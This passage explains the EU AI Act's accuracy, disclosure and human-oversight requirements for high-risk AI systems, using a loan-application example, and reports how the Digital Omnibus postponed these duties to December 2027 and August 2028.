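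"Consistently" here means keeping up the required standard over time, so a system with some randomness can comply even if it gives different outputs when someone repeats a request. The Act also sets no general figure for accuracy, because the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring foreseeability, because a system's instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect its accuracy. If a provider knew that its program for reading loan applications made more errors on handwritten forms, it would have to disclose this, and a bank could then send those forms to its staff. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must also be able to understand its limits and override its output. But the Act doesn't require a provider to prefer a system whose errors follow a pattern, or to supply a forecast for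 each case.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Until those dates, the Act doesn't oblige providers to disclose where their high-risk systems are likely to fail, so a deployer that wants to know has to ask the provider or run its own tests.
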